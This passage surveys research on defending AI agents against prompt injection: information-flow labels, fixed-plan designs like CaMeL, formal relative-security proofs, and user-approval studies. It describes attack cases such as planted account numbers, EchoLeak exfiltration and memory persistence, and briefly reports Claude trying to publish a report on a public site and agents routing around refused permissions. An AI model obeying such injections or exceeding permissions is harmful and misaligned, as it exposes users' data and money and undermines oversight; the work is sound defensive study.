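One safer approach is robust declassification, which releases data despite the restrictions on its label only when nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision. Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel allows a message if the agent chose to send it in a trusted context, or if every member of the channel may already read the contents. Otherwise, the user sees the names of the people who would gain access and decides whether to allow the message. A planted instruction therefore can't trigger a leak without the user's approval.

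Other exceptions could undo much of the protection. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted once an injection classifier has cleared it, though they warn against weakening the guarantee. The label would then be only as reliable as the classifier, which adaptive attacks can often fool.

### Labels that survive until the next request

An agent with memory can carry an attack from one day to the next. Suppose a user asks it on Monday to fetch an invoice and save the details, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If an attacker put their own account number in the invoice and the agent stored it without labelling it as untrusted, Tuesday's payment would go to the attacker.

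The system in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with its label and a description. On Tuesday, the planning model sees only the invoice's description, which is enough for it to reuse the invoice. The model writes a complete plan, and ordinary code traces the labels through it before any tool runs. Loading the invoice restores the label stored with it on Monday, so a plan to pay an untrusted account number fails this check. SPA also labels decisions, so a step that runs only when an untrusted condition is true counts as untrusted.

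Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. They also made a version that splits each task into several requests. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Test | Label checks | Utility with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
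| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Successive requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Successive requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by almost half. In the single-request test, they rejected about 53% of runs, typically because the plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. SPA can't endorse untrusted data, meaning relabel it as trusted, so under a strict policy it can't pay even a legitimate invoice if the account number comes from the invoice. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling individual fields and endorsing data after an explicit check to recover some of the lost utility.

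The security benefit of the labels is harder to judge, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. When the researchers turned the checks off and showed the stored data directly to the planning model, attacks still succeeded only 0.6% of the time, so the benchmark barely tested SPA against the delayed attacks it is meant to stop. The 0.2% in the table is also too high, since the benchmark counted two runs as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan.

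### When one agent takes orders from another

CaMeL and SPA both assume that the request comes from a trusted user. That assumption can fail when an agent gets its instructions from another agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which a coordinator delegated work to a database agent and a notification agent. The researchers asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

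The database agent and the coordinator kept to their original programs, but the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its written request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering* because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

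Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction and accompanying data. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the data keeps its tags. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. So the coordinator can write "send the attached summary to Julie", but it can't paste the summary into the instruction.

The researchers then adapted AgentDojo for several agents and tested five models, with 949 attacked runs for each set-up. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents relied on boundary laundering. The attacks weren't especially strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. The researchers also left CaMeL's data policies empty, so the tests measured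 protection against added steps, not against false addresses or amounts.

The interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when the value depends on an untrusted condition, which is the kind of dependency that SPA tracks. A better attacker might be able to exploit this gap.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures came from committing to a program too early. For example, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the coordinator, which had already written its program, continued without detecting the substitution.

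### Which tasks fit a plan fixed in advance

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu et al., 2026) sorts web tasks by how much the agent has to learn during the task. Adding the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a shopping cart needs only a fixed program that searches, sorts and adds. Summarising product reviews also needs a model to read the reviews, but the model doesn't have to choose any actions. Completing every action item in the user's incoming email doesn't fit the paradigm, because nobody can list the actions before reading the email.

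By this classification, 81% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, need only a fixed program. The other 19% also need a model to interpret text, and none need a new plan. But this analysis, by Piet and colleagues, assumes that each site offers a complete, documented list of operations such as "add to cart", which most sites don't. An agent that works through the screen instead has to plan individual clicks, and the effect of each click depends on the page.

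Chow and colleagues wrote the missing lists by hand for WebArena's sites and built an agent, Baya, that uses them. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent that could also call website operations directly. On a separate security benchmark, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the ordinary agent. So a fixed plan doesn't have to make an agent less useful, at least where someone has described the site well. Baya took almost four times as long, and its designers don't claim that it prevents outcome manipulation.

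Planning ahead can work even without such a list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that single-shot planning is viable for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The main limitation it identifies is tasks that depend on what the agent finds. Piet and colleagues add that a model still has to locate each button on the screen, so a deceptive page could make a planned click land on the wrong one.

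Benchmarks probably make fixed plans look more widely useful than they are. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the tools return. The second count is probably higher because a fixed plan can cover some possibilities in advance, for example by creating an event only if there is a meeting request.

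Preparing for every possibility is impractical in work such as debugging. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to run tests and fix whatever fails. Each failure determines which file to open next, and each fix can cause a new failure. A fixed plan can fail even in a routine job. If a billing service has moved since the planning model learned its address, the agent may keep calling the old one. *Kaer* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 14 tasks with obstacles that a plan written beforehand can't anticipate, such as an experiment's dataset turning out to require web access.

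For such work, Xiang and colleagues would let a model approve changes to the plan, but show it only a structured description of each change, not the raw text behind it. An attacker would have much less room to persuade the model. The researchers accept that this gives up a full guarantee, and argue that general-purpose agents should aim to make attacks difficult while staying useful.

No design can keep an email from influencing an agent's decisions if the user wants the agent to do whatever the email says. The agent could instead show the user the tasks in the email and treat each one the user approves as a new request. But the user may not notice that an attacker wrote one of them.

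## What can be proved about a contained agent

A mathematical proof can cover every injected email and every way a fooled model might respond, which no test can do. But it applies only to a simplified model of the agent and a precise definition of "secure". It is surprisingly hard to find a definition that useful agents can meet.

### Noninterference, and a useful assistant that fails it

The classic definition, noninterference, dates from 1982. It requires that an outside observer see the same thing whatever the secrets inside the system are. For an agent, let $s$ be the user's private data, $x$ the content the attacker writes, and $O(s,x)$ everything the attacker then observes, such as messages sent to the attacker's address. The agent satisfies noninterference if

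$$O(s_1,x)=O(s_2,x)\quad\text{for all } s_1, s_2 \text{ and } x.$$

Two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to the attacker, who therefore learns nothing about the secrets.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. The sender gets one reply if the user is free on Tuesday and a different one if she is busy. An attacker can request a meeting like anyone else, so the assistant fails noninterference even though it does what its user wants.

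The usual fix is to declassify some secrets under a release policy. A policy for this assistant might let it send the calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Writing one policy is practical for a program that does the same job for years, but an agent may get a new task with every request, and each task needs its own policy. The policy also describes only what the agent may release, not what a prompt injection adds. Robust declassification doesn't help here, because the stranger's email triggers the release.

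An agent isn't necessarily insecure because its model obeys an injected instruction. Suppose an attacker's email orders an assistant to send the user's availability, and the assistant obeys. The attacker learns only what a polite meeting request would have revealed.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Relative security takes the release policy from the task itself. Researchers developed the idea to determine whether processors that save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed leak anything that ordinary execution doesn't. Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey applied the idea to agents in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*.

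The paper compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which is fixed before either reads any untrusted content. The reference agent's model can read an email to summarise it, but never follows instructions in it. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

To make this exact, let $\text{Sec}(r)$ be the secrets in a run $r$, $\text{Act}(r)$ the untrusted content the agent reads, and $\text{Obs}(r)$ what the attacker observes. Two runs $r_1$ and $r_2$ form a leak if

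$$\text{Act}(r_1)=\text{Act}(r_2)\quad\text{and}\quad \text{Obs}(r_1)\neq \text{Obs}(r_2).$$

The attacker sent the same emails both times but saw different results, which reveals something about the secrets. For every such pair, the reference agent must have two runs $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ that form a leak of the same secrets:

$$\text{Sec}(\hat r_i)=\text{Sec}(r_i),\quad \text{Act}(\hat r_1)=\text{Act}(\hat r_2),\quad \text{Obs}(\hat r_1)\neq \text{Obs}(\hat r_2).$$

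Each reference run must also start with the same memory as the real run it matches. The emails in the two runs can differ, so the reference run can contain a genuine meeting request where the real run contains an injected instruction.

In the paper's first example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. If the model follows the instruction, different account numbers produce different web requests, which the attacker can see. The reference agent reveals nothing to the attacker because the plan doesn't include opening a web page. This summariser is therefore not relatively secure.

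Now suppose the monitor blocks the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The fooled model still tries to open the page, but the monitor stops it, so the attacker sees nothing. This version is relatively secure, and the block doesn't affect Alice's task, which never needed the web.

The meeting assistant passes even if it obeys an email ordering it to send the calendar, because a genuine request would make the reference agent send the same calendar. If the assistant also holds a private reset code from another task, and an email gets it to include that code, it fails, because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

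An agent can meet this definition even when an injection makes it reveal a secret outright. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, an agent tells callers whether the four-digit PIN they give is correct, and an injection makes it send the correct PIN. The agent is still relatively secure, because for any two possible PINs, some guess would get different answers from the reference agent. But the attacker learns from one message what might otherwise take thousands of guesses. The PIN agent fails the paper's stricter version, uniform relative security, which requires a stand-in message that doesn't depend on the secrets.

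Relative security also limits only what an injection adds, so someone still has to check what the plan reveals by itself. A further theorem implies that if the reference agent never reveals more than, say, the user's calendar, then a relatively secure agent never does either, so a reviewer can check the plan as if prompt injection didn't exist.

### The fence theorem

Dongol calls the monitor that protected Alice's account number a fence. The fence theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

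- The monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never grants those tools back.
- Each injection the model obeys is a single tool call, and the plan doesn't store the result.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't look at a secret or at the monitor's answers before deciding whether to obey.

Within these limits, the attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction, when it obeys, and which secrets it puts into the call. The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's visible calls, but not their timing.

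The proof compares the two agents step by step. They behave identically until the first untrusted read, because before then there are no injected instructions to obey. After that, whenever the real agent makes an injected call, the reference agent waits. The monitor refuses the call without any visible sign, and the refusal changes neither the monitor's state nor the plan's data, so the two agents match again. Every real run therefore has a reference run with the same secrets, emails and observations. This also satisfies the uniform version of the definition. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the whole theory, which is about 31,600 lines long.

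The timing of the containment matters. In three of the paper's examples, it starts when the plan itself calls a lock that removes the tool for sending messages.

| Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Lock before reading the email | Nothing |

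A processor needs a barrier only immediately before the code that would leak data. A prompt injection supplies its own leaking call, which the model can make at any point after reading the injection. If an agent's barrier comes later than that reading, the model can leak data before reaching it.

An agent that handles requests all day has to get its tools back at some point. If that happens while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can follow the email's instructions then. Restoring the tools only at the start of a fresh session is safe, as long as the model doesn't keep following those instructions forever and no injected instructions carry over into the new session. In 2024 Johann Rehberger showed that a document could make ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which was loaded into every later conversation. In Dongol's model of this attack, a fence fails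 if it treats the memory as trusted, and treating the memory as untrusted content restores the guarantee.

The single-call condition excludes attacks that need no tool call of their own. Suppose a plan sends the text of an email back to its sender, and an injected program overwrites the stored text with a secret. The plan itself then sends the secret, using a tool the fence had to leave available. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes prevents this, but the fence must then cover reading too. Otherwise an injected program could reveal something about the secret by choosing which of two pages to open on the attacker's server.

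The condition about the schedule is harder to justify for a real language model, because the secret may be in the model's context when it follows or ignores an injected instruction. The paper leaves such models to future work.

A monitor can also make an agent useless. If the task is to read an email and reply to it, revoking the tool for sending mail blocks the legitimate reply. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent it uses for comparison has the same monitor and can't reply either. A monitor that denies every request trivially satisfies relative security, so a designer has to measure separately how many tasks the agent completes.

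The shared monitor also means that removing a tool can make an agent fail even though the attacker learns no more than before. Suppose a plan emails a report to the attacker by design, and an injection sends the same report through a web address. The agent passes because the reference agent reveals the report too. If the designer removes the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the report but the agent still does, so the agent fails.

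### Approvals, budgets and allow-lists

A designer who can't use a fence might ask the user to approve each message instead. In one of the paper's examples, Alice approves a reply, but her approval allows the next message whatever it contains. An email contains an injected instruction to send her private data, and the model follows it after she approves the reply but before the plan sends it. The monitor allows the message containing her private data, which uses up the approval, and then blocks Alice's reply.

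If Alice approves only the exact arguments of the call, the monitor blocks the message containing the private data and her reply goes out. An attacker who only reads messages learns nothing extra, provided the model eventually stops following the injected instructions. An attacker who measures timing can still learn a little. If the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the injected message passes the check and arrives one step early, so the attacker can tell that the data and the reply match.

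A budget limits how many calls an agent makes but not which ones. Suppose the assistant with the reset code may send one message per run. The attacker sends a real meeting request that also asks for the code, and the model obeys before sending the plan's reply. The one permitted message contains the code, and the monitor blocks the calendar. The shop's refund cap works because dollars are interchangeable, but a cap of one message is no protection if that message can contain any secret. A budget prevents leaks by message if the plan uses it up before the agent reads anything untrusted.

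An allow-list of web addresses can leak private data even when no request contains any. An injection could tell the agent to open a permitted newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden page if it is 1. An attacker who can see visits to the newsletter learns the bit from whether the agent visits. The paper's basic attacker model does not cover this leak, because it compares only runs in which the attacker sees the same number of calls. A second attacker model, which tracks when each step happens, does cover it. A proof about an allow-list therefore means little unless it states what the attacker can see.

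### Harmful acts that leak nothing

Relative security covers only leaks of information. In one attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, a bill contains an injected instruction that makes the agent pay the attacker a fixed sum as well as the bill. The attacker learns nothing new from the payment, so the agent still counts as relatively secure.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) defines relative integrity to cover such cases. The definition applies to the sequence of trusted inputs the agent receives and effects it causes, such as payments and deletions. If untrusted content can change that sequence, the reference agent must also be able to produce the changed sequence, given the same trusted inputs and possibly a different email.

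Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the model obeys whatever the invoice says. The test compares this agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan. If the invoice adds "also pay Mallory £1000", the agent fails, because no invoice can make the reference agent pay twice. It also fails if it obeys an instruction to delete Bob's email. But it passes if the invoice says "change the payee to Mallory", because an invoice that named Mallory as the payee would have the same effect on the reference agent. The user may still lose the money, because the plan is to pay whoever the invoice names. Both agents follow that plan, so comparing them can't detect this weakness.

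The fence theorem also holds for relative integrity, but in the banking example the fence blocks payment of the legitimate bill too. A list of approved payees stops payments to strangers and allows the legitimate bill to be paid, but an injection can still make the agent pay an approved company twice.

An agent can have either relative integrity or relative security without the other. An email attack called EchoLeak made Microsoft 365 Copilot put private data into the address of an image in its answer. In Dongol's model, the agent loads such images anyway, so it has relative integrity but not relative security.

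An agent can also have both and still be unsafe. In the online game Tensor Trust, players write prompts that tell a model to let in anyone who gives the right access code. The input "[correct password]" got past 43 of these defences, which used 36 different codes. Dongol imagined a private record behind each defence and replayed the models' recorded answers.

The reference version compares the access code correctly. It reveals whether a guess is right, which is enough to match the leak under relative security. It also releases the record to someone with the right code, which matches the effect under relative integrity. But no single input opens every honest gate, so a third property, relative robustness, requires the same reference runs to match both the leak and the effects. The 43 defences lack this property, but they have it once an ordinary program compares the access codes.

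### What the proofs leave out

All these results require a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. They don't apply to ordinary agents, whose model chooses each call as it goes, because there is no reference agent to compare them with. They also assume the plan is right. If the planner misunderstands a request and writes a step that deletes the mailbox, the reference agent deletes it too. Nor do the results cover groups of agents, side channels, or tools whose replies depend on the agent's query, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

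*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* also lists seven things that a real deployment must get right before its theorems apply:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Trusted code executes the plan, and the model can't skip or alter steps | The model writes the outgoing email call itself and changes the recipient |
| Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor | The agent has a browser the monitor doesn't control |
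| Content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | A page enters the context before the fence goes up |
| The attacker can't see refusals | An error message or public log shows a blocked request |
| The attacker can't see the agent's internal steps | Displaying an answer loads an image from the attacker's server |
| A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content | The agent's memory carries an instruction over |
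| The attacker can't write to trusted sources | The calendar accepts invitations from strangers |

Several published attacks exploited one of these failures. The proofs are still useful to engineers because each assumption is something specific to check in the running system.

### Proving that the labels work

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, kept noninterference and proved it for label tracking. They present the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value in it, as well as the conversation with the model, carries labels for secrecy and trust. A program can start a separate conversation for untrusted text and run code that the model writes. The noninterference theorem covers every program in the language, so the agent doesn't need a plan with a particular structure.

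Label tracking is easy to get wrong, as a gap in CaMeL shows. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a customer's balance is below some amount. A tracker that marks the variable as secret only when it changes will leave it marked public if the program skips the change. But the unchanged value reveals that the balance is not below that amount, and the agent can send that value out because it is marked public. LLMbda blocks programs that try to change public conversation history after a decision based on a secret.

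Language models are random, so two runs with the same secrets can differ. The theorem therefore compares probabilities. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the distributions of what an observer sees when two inputs differ only in data hidden from that observer, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the probabilities that the program never finishes, for instance because a label check stops it. The theorem implies that

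$$\Delta(\mu_1,\mu_2)\le \frac{d_1+d_2}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the statistical distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. If the program always finishes, the observer learns nothing. If it sometimes stops, whether it stops may depend on a secret.

That small leak becomes serious if an attacker can repeat it. CaMeL restarts a failed program from a loop outside its label tracking, so an attacker could in principle extract a whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues put the loop inside the tracked program. Their agent, Randori, tests its code on an artificial copy of the world until it works, and only then runs it on real data.

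The proofs are in Lean and cover the interpreter that actually calls the language model. Most such proofs cover only a description of the software, and the software could differ from that description.

Useful tasks still need endorsements, and LLMbda makes each one an explicit command in the program. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't cause secrets to leak, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses. In Randori, the planning model writes the endorsements along with the rest of the program, before it sees any outside data. This means nobody has to write a policy for each task, but the theorems don't prevent the planning model from endorsing too much.

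The researchers tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The planner endorsed the file's contents, so the payment passed the label check. Without endorsements, Randori blocked this attack, but the share of tasks that Qwen3.7-plus completed when there was no attack fell from 75% to 62.5%.

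The labels contributed less than the figure of 2 in 1,296 suggests. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. The calculus also assumes that every data source is part of the program, so a developer who connects it to outside tools has to label the tools' data correctly and put checks on every sensitive action.

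### A definition for agents without a fixed plan

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define security for the ordinary kind of agent, which chooses its actions one at a time. They judge each action in its context, using four properties:

- Task alignment: the user's objective is permitted, and the run so far serves it.
- Action alignment: this action serves the objective.
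- Source authorization: the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources, or the action serves the objective anyway.
- Data isolation: everyone who receives data is allowed to receive it from its source.

The framework defines an indirect prompt injection as an instruction from an unauthenticated source that causes an action that doesn't serve the objective. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F is therefore harmless if the user asked the agent to follow the recipe, while an email's instruction to send out all customer data is an attack. Unlike relative security, the framework also covers harmful actions that leak nothing.

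But it offers no way to prove that an agent is secure. Checking the properties would require two "oracles", idealised functions that nobody knows how to build reliably. One would identify which text caused an action, and the other would determine whether the action serves the user's goal. The second faces the old problem of deciding which actions a task justifies, and the approximations now in use include other language models, which an attacker may also fool. Relative security avoids the first problem by comparing whole runs, so it doesn't need to identify which text caused an action.

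Siu and colleagues don't claim that their four properties are sufficient. They note that an agent could copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later make the folder readable by everyone. Each action might serve the task, but together they expose the file.

The formal definition also makes the third property, source authorization, redundant. Any action that serves the objective automatically satisfies it, and action alignment already requires actions to serve the objective, so source authorization never rules out anything more. This conflicts with one of the paper's own examples, in which a cooking assistant ordering ingredients follows an instruction on the recipe page to use a particular payment card. The paper calls this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but it also states that the purchase serves the user's objective, which means the purchase satisfies source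 authorization as formally defined.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes using the same four properties as the core definition for security benchmarks. Anyone building a benchmark on them would first have to decide whether the recipe page's instruction is an attack.

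## How harm still gets through a contained agent

An agent can pass every check and still send the user's money to a thief. In Dongol's invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay whoever the invoice names, so an invoice that names the thief breaks no rule. Even perfect enforcement doesn't prevent this kind of harm. Harm also gets through when someone writes the wrong policy, a user approves the wrong request, or data leaves by a route that nobody is checking.

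### Harm that the rules allow

*ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that change a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, without changing the agent's choice of tool. A monitor that checks only the tool's name would let the payment through. The ToolFence system also restricts which sources may supply each sensitive argument, so an invoice can't replace a payee the user has named. It cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to nearly zero.

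Containment helps less when the agent has to look something up. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. An attacker plants a false correction in the transaction record, so the agent uses the right tool and pays the right person, but sends half of an inflated total. Requiring the user to supply the amount would stop the attack, but it would also block the user's request, which relies on the agent to find the total. The better defences are a cap on transfers and a transaction record that outsiders can't edit.

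Agents are most exposed to prompt injection when the user's request leaves the choice of action open. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that keeps rewriting injected text to get past a defence, using only feedback on whether attempts succeed. It sorts users' tasks by how much the request specifies. A request may state the action and all its details, state the action but leave the details to a document, or leave even the choice of action to the document. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind of task. Defences such as Progent derive the permitted actions from the user's request, so they can rule out very little when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says.

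### Why forged records are hard to refuse

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, proved a limit on how well any system can handle such tasks from text alone. Suppose a system has to decide whether to allow a payment to the account named in a record, and nothing except the text indicates who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that it allows the payment when the record is legitimate, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

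$$p_L - p_A \le TV(P_L, P_A),$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of the text in the two cases and $TV$ is the total variation distance between them. If the distance is 0.1 and the system pays 95% of genuine invoices, it must pay at least 85% of forged ones. An attacker who imitates genuine invoices perfectly brings the distance down to zero, and the system then pays both kinds equally often.

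This is a more general form of the travel-refund dilemma. A better model can't resolve it, because it would still have only the same text. The system needs information that the attacker can't imitate, such as a supplier's digital signature or the account number the company paid last month. But a signature shows only where a document came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against treating it as proof that the contents are correct or safe, and someone who takes over a supplier's systems could sign a false invoice.

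Many systems instead ask the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues object that the attacker can then deceive the user, and that repeated requests wear the user out. They call these tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

### Harm from words alone

A monitor that blocks harmful actions can't stop a false summary, because there is no action to block. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this harm from their goals. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also places incorrect email summaries and phishing links in an agent's replies outside the scope of its defence.

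Suppose a company's agent can read suppliers' emails but can't make payments. An attacker's email gets it to report that a supplier has changed banks, and an employee then updates the payment details. The company loses as much as if the agent had made the payment.

The same lie can be more convincing in the agent's summary than in an email sent straight to the employee. The summary can hide clues that the employee would have noticed in the email, such as an odd sender address, and it makes the lie seem to come from the company's own assistant. The attacker may also instruct the model to hide where the lie came from. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the malicious email contained an instruction not to refer to that email.

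Ordinary code can partly remedy this by displaying where an answer came from. A system with information-flow labels already records that a summary depends on an outside email, so it could show the sender's address beside the summary. The summary might still be false, and the employee would have to look at the address, but a compromised model couldn't remove the address.

### Rules that are too broad

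Whoever writes the policy can easily allow more than they intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent asks to search for pricing data, and the user, tired of such requests, picks "Always Allow". This permission covers the search tool everywhere, not just in the sales folder. Without having to ask again, the agent later searches the user's whole home directory and emails out sensitive files it finds there, using an email tool the user has also approved.

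Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of the rules were very broad. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ariel Fogel of OWASP said that lists of pre-approved commands have made some attacks easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

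Li and colleagues' ConLeash system lets users grant narrower permissions, such as searching only the sales folder, and asks again when a call goes beyond what the user has approved. In tests on 984 sequences of tool calls, it let 98.3% of legitimate calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 95.5%.

Even a narrow permission may not capture what the user meant. Agents refused permission for one step typically look for another way to reach the same goal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. That is helpful if the user objected only to opening a particular file, but not if they objected to the goal itself. An agent can overstep without any attacker. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish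 it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

### When other text passes for the user's words

A policy derived from the user's request also depends on the system correctly identifying what the user said. When a conversation grows too long for the model to handle, agent software replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted this summary as a user message. A program that derives permissions from the latest user message then treats the summary as the user's request.

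In a test of how an attacker could exploit this, a user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain data and contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. A version of Progent that writes a new policy for each request then allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. It never allowed this when it worked from the user's own words. In a further test, an agent acting under the faulty policies paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

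Progent normally writes its policy from the first request, which avoids this problem but makes the agent much less useful. In the researchers' tests without attacks, agents with a fixed policy completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a policy for each request. Fei and colleagues suggest keeping an authenticated copy of the user's messages and deriving the policy only from that copy, while the agent continues to work from the summary. With this fix, no attacks succeeded in 40 runs.

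The fix still treats everything in the user's messages as the user's own words, including text pasted from a web page. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the labels are then wrong from the start. An application could treat pasted text as an untrusted document and ask the user to type what to do with it. But this would annoy someone who pastes a colleague's task list and wants the agent to carry it out.

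Labels can also go missing between agents through what Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. In one of their tests, a user asked for two people to be sent feedback on their websites, and an instruction on one site got an agent to send someone else a malicious link.

### How often people approve without reading

Approval requests are meant to catch what the rules miss, but people don't read most of them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them.

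Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, so they are willing to refuse when they think about the request.

Anthropic tested how closely people check permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

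The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approvals with auto mode. Even so, real users would have to be many times more careful than the testers for their approval to be a reliable barrier.

Most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Many requests are also hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

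### Whether asking less often helps

If people approve carelessly because they see too many requests, showing them fewer should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

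One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, and the referred actions included all seven that went too far. The remaining participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about every action | A model chose when to ask | Participants wrote rules |
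|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests seen | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unneeded actions approved, when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unneeded actions blocked, by rule or by refusal | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who saw fewer requests didn't refuse more of the unneeded actions. Those who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. Their 66.8% approval rate is partly a selection effect, since people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it. But the group also blocked the smallest share overall, even when the actions its rules stopped are included.

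The study gives no support to the hope that fewer requests alone will produce better decisions, but it also doesn't show that asking less often makes people careless. The three designs differed in several ways, the participants who joined later all went into the rule-writing group, and only the difference from the group that saw every action remained significant after statistical correction. Eighteen requests may also have been too few to tire anyone. There was no attacker either, and people might have been warier of something that looked malicious.

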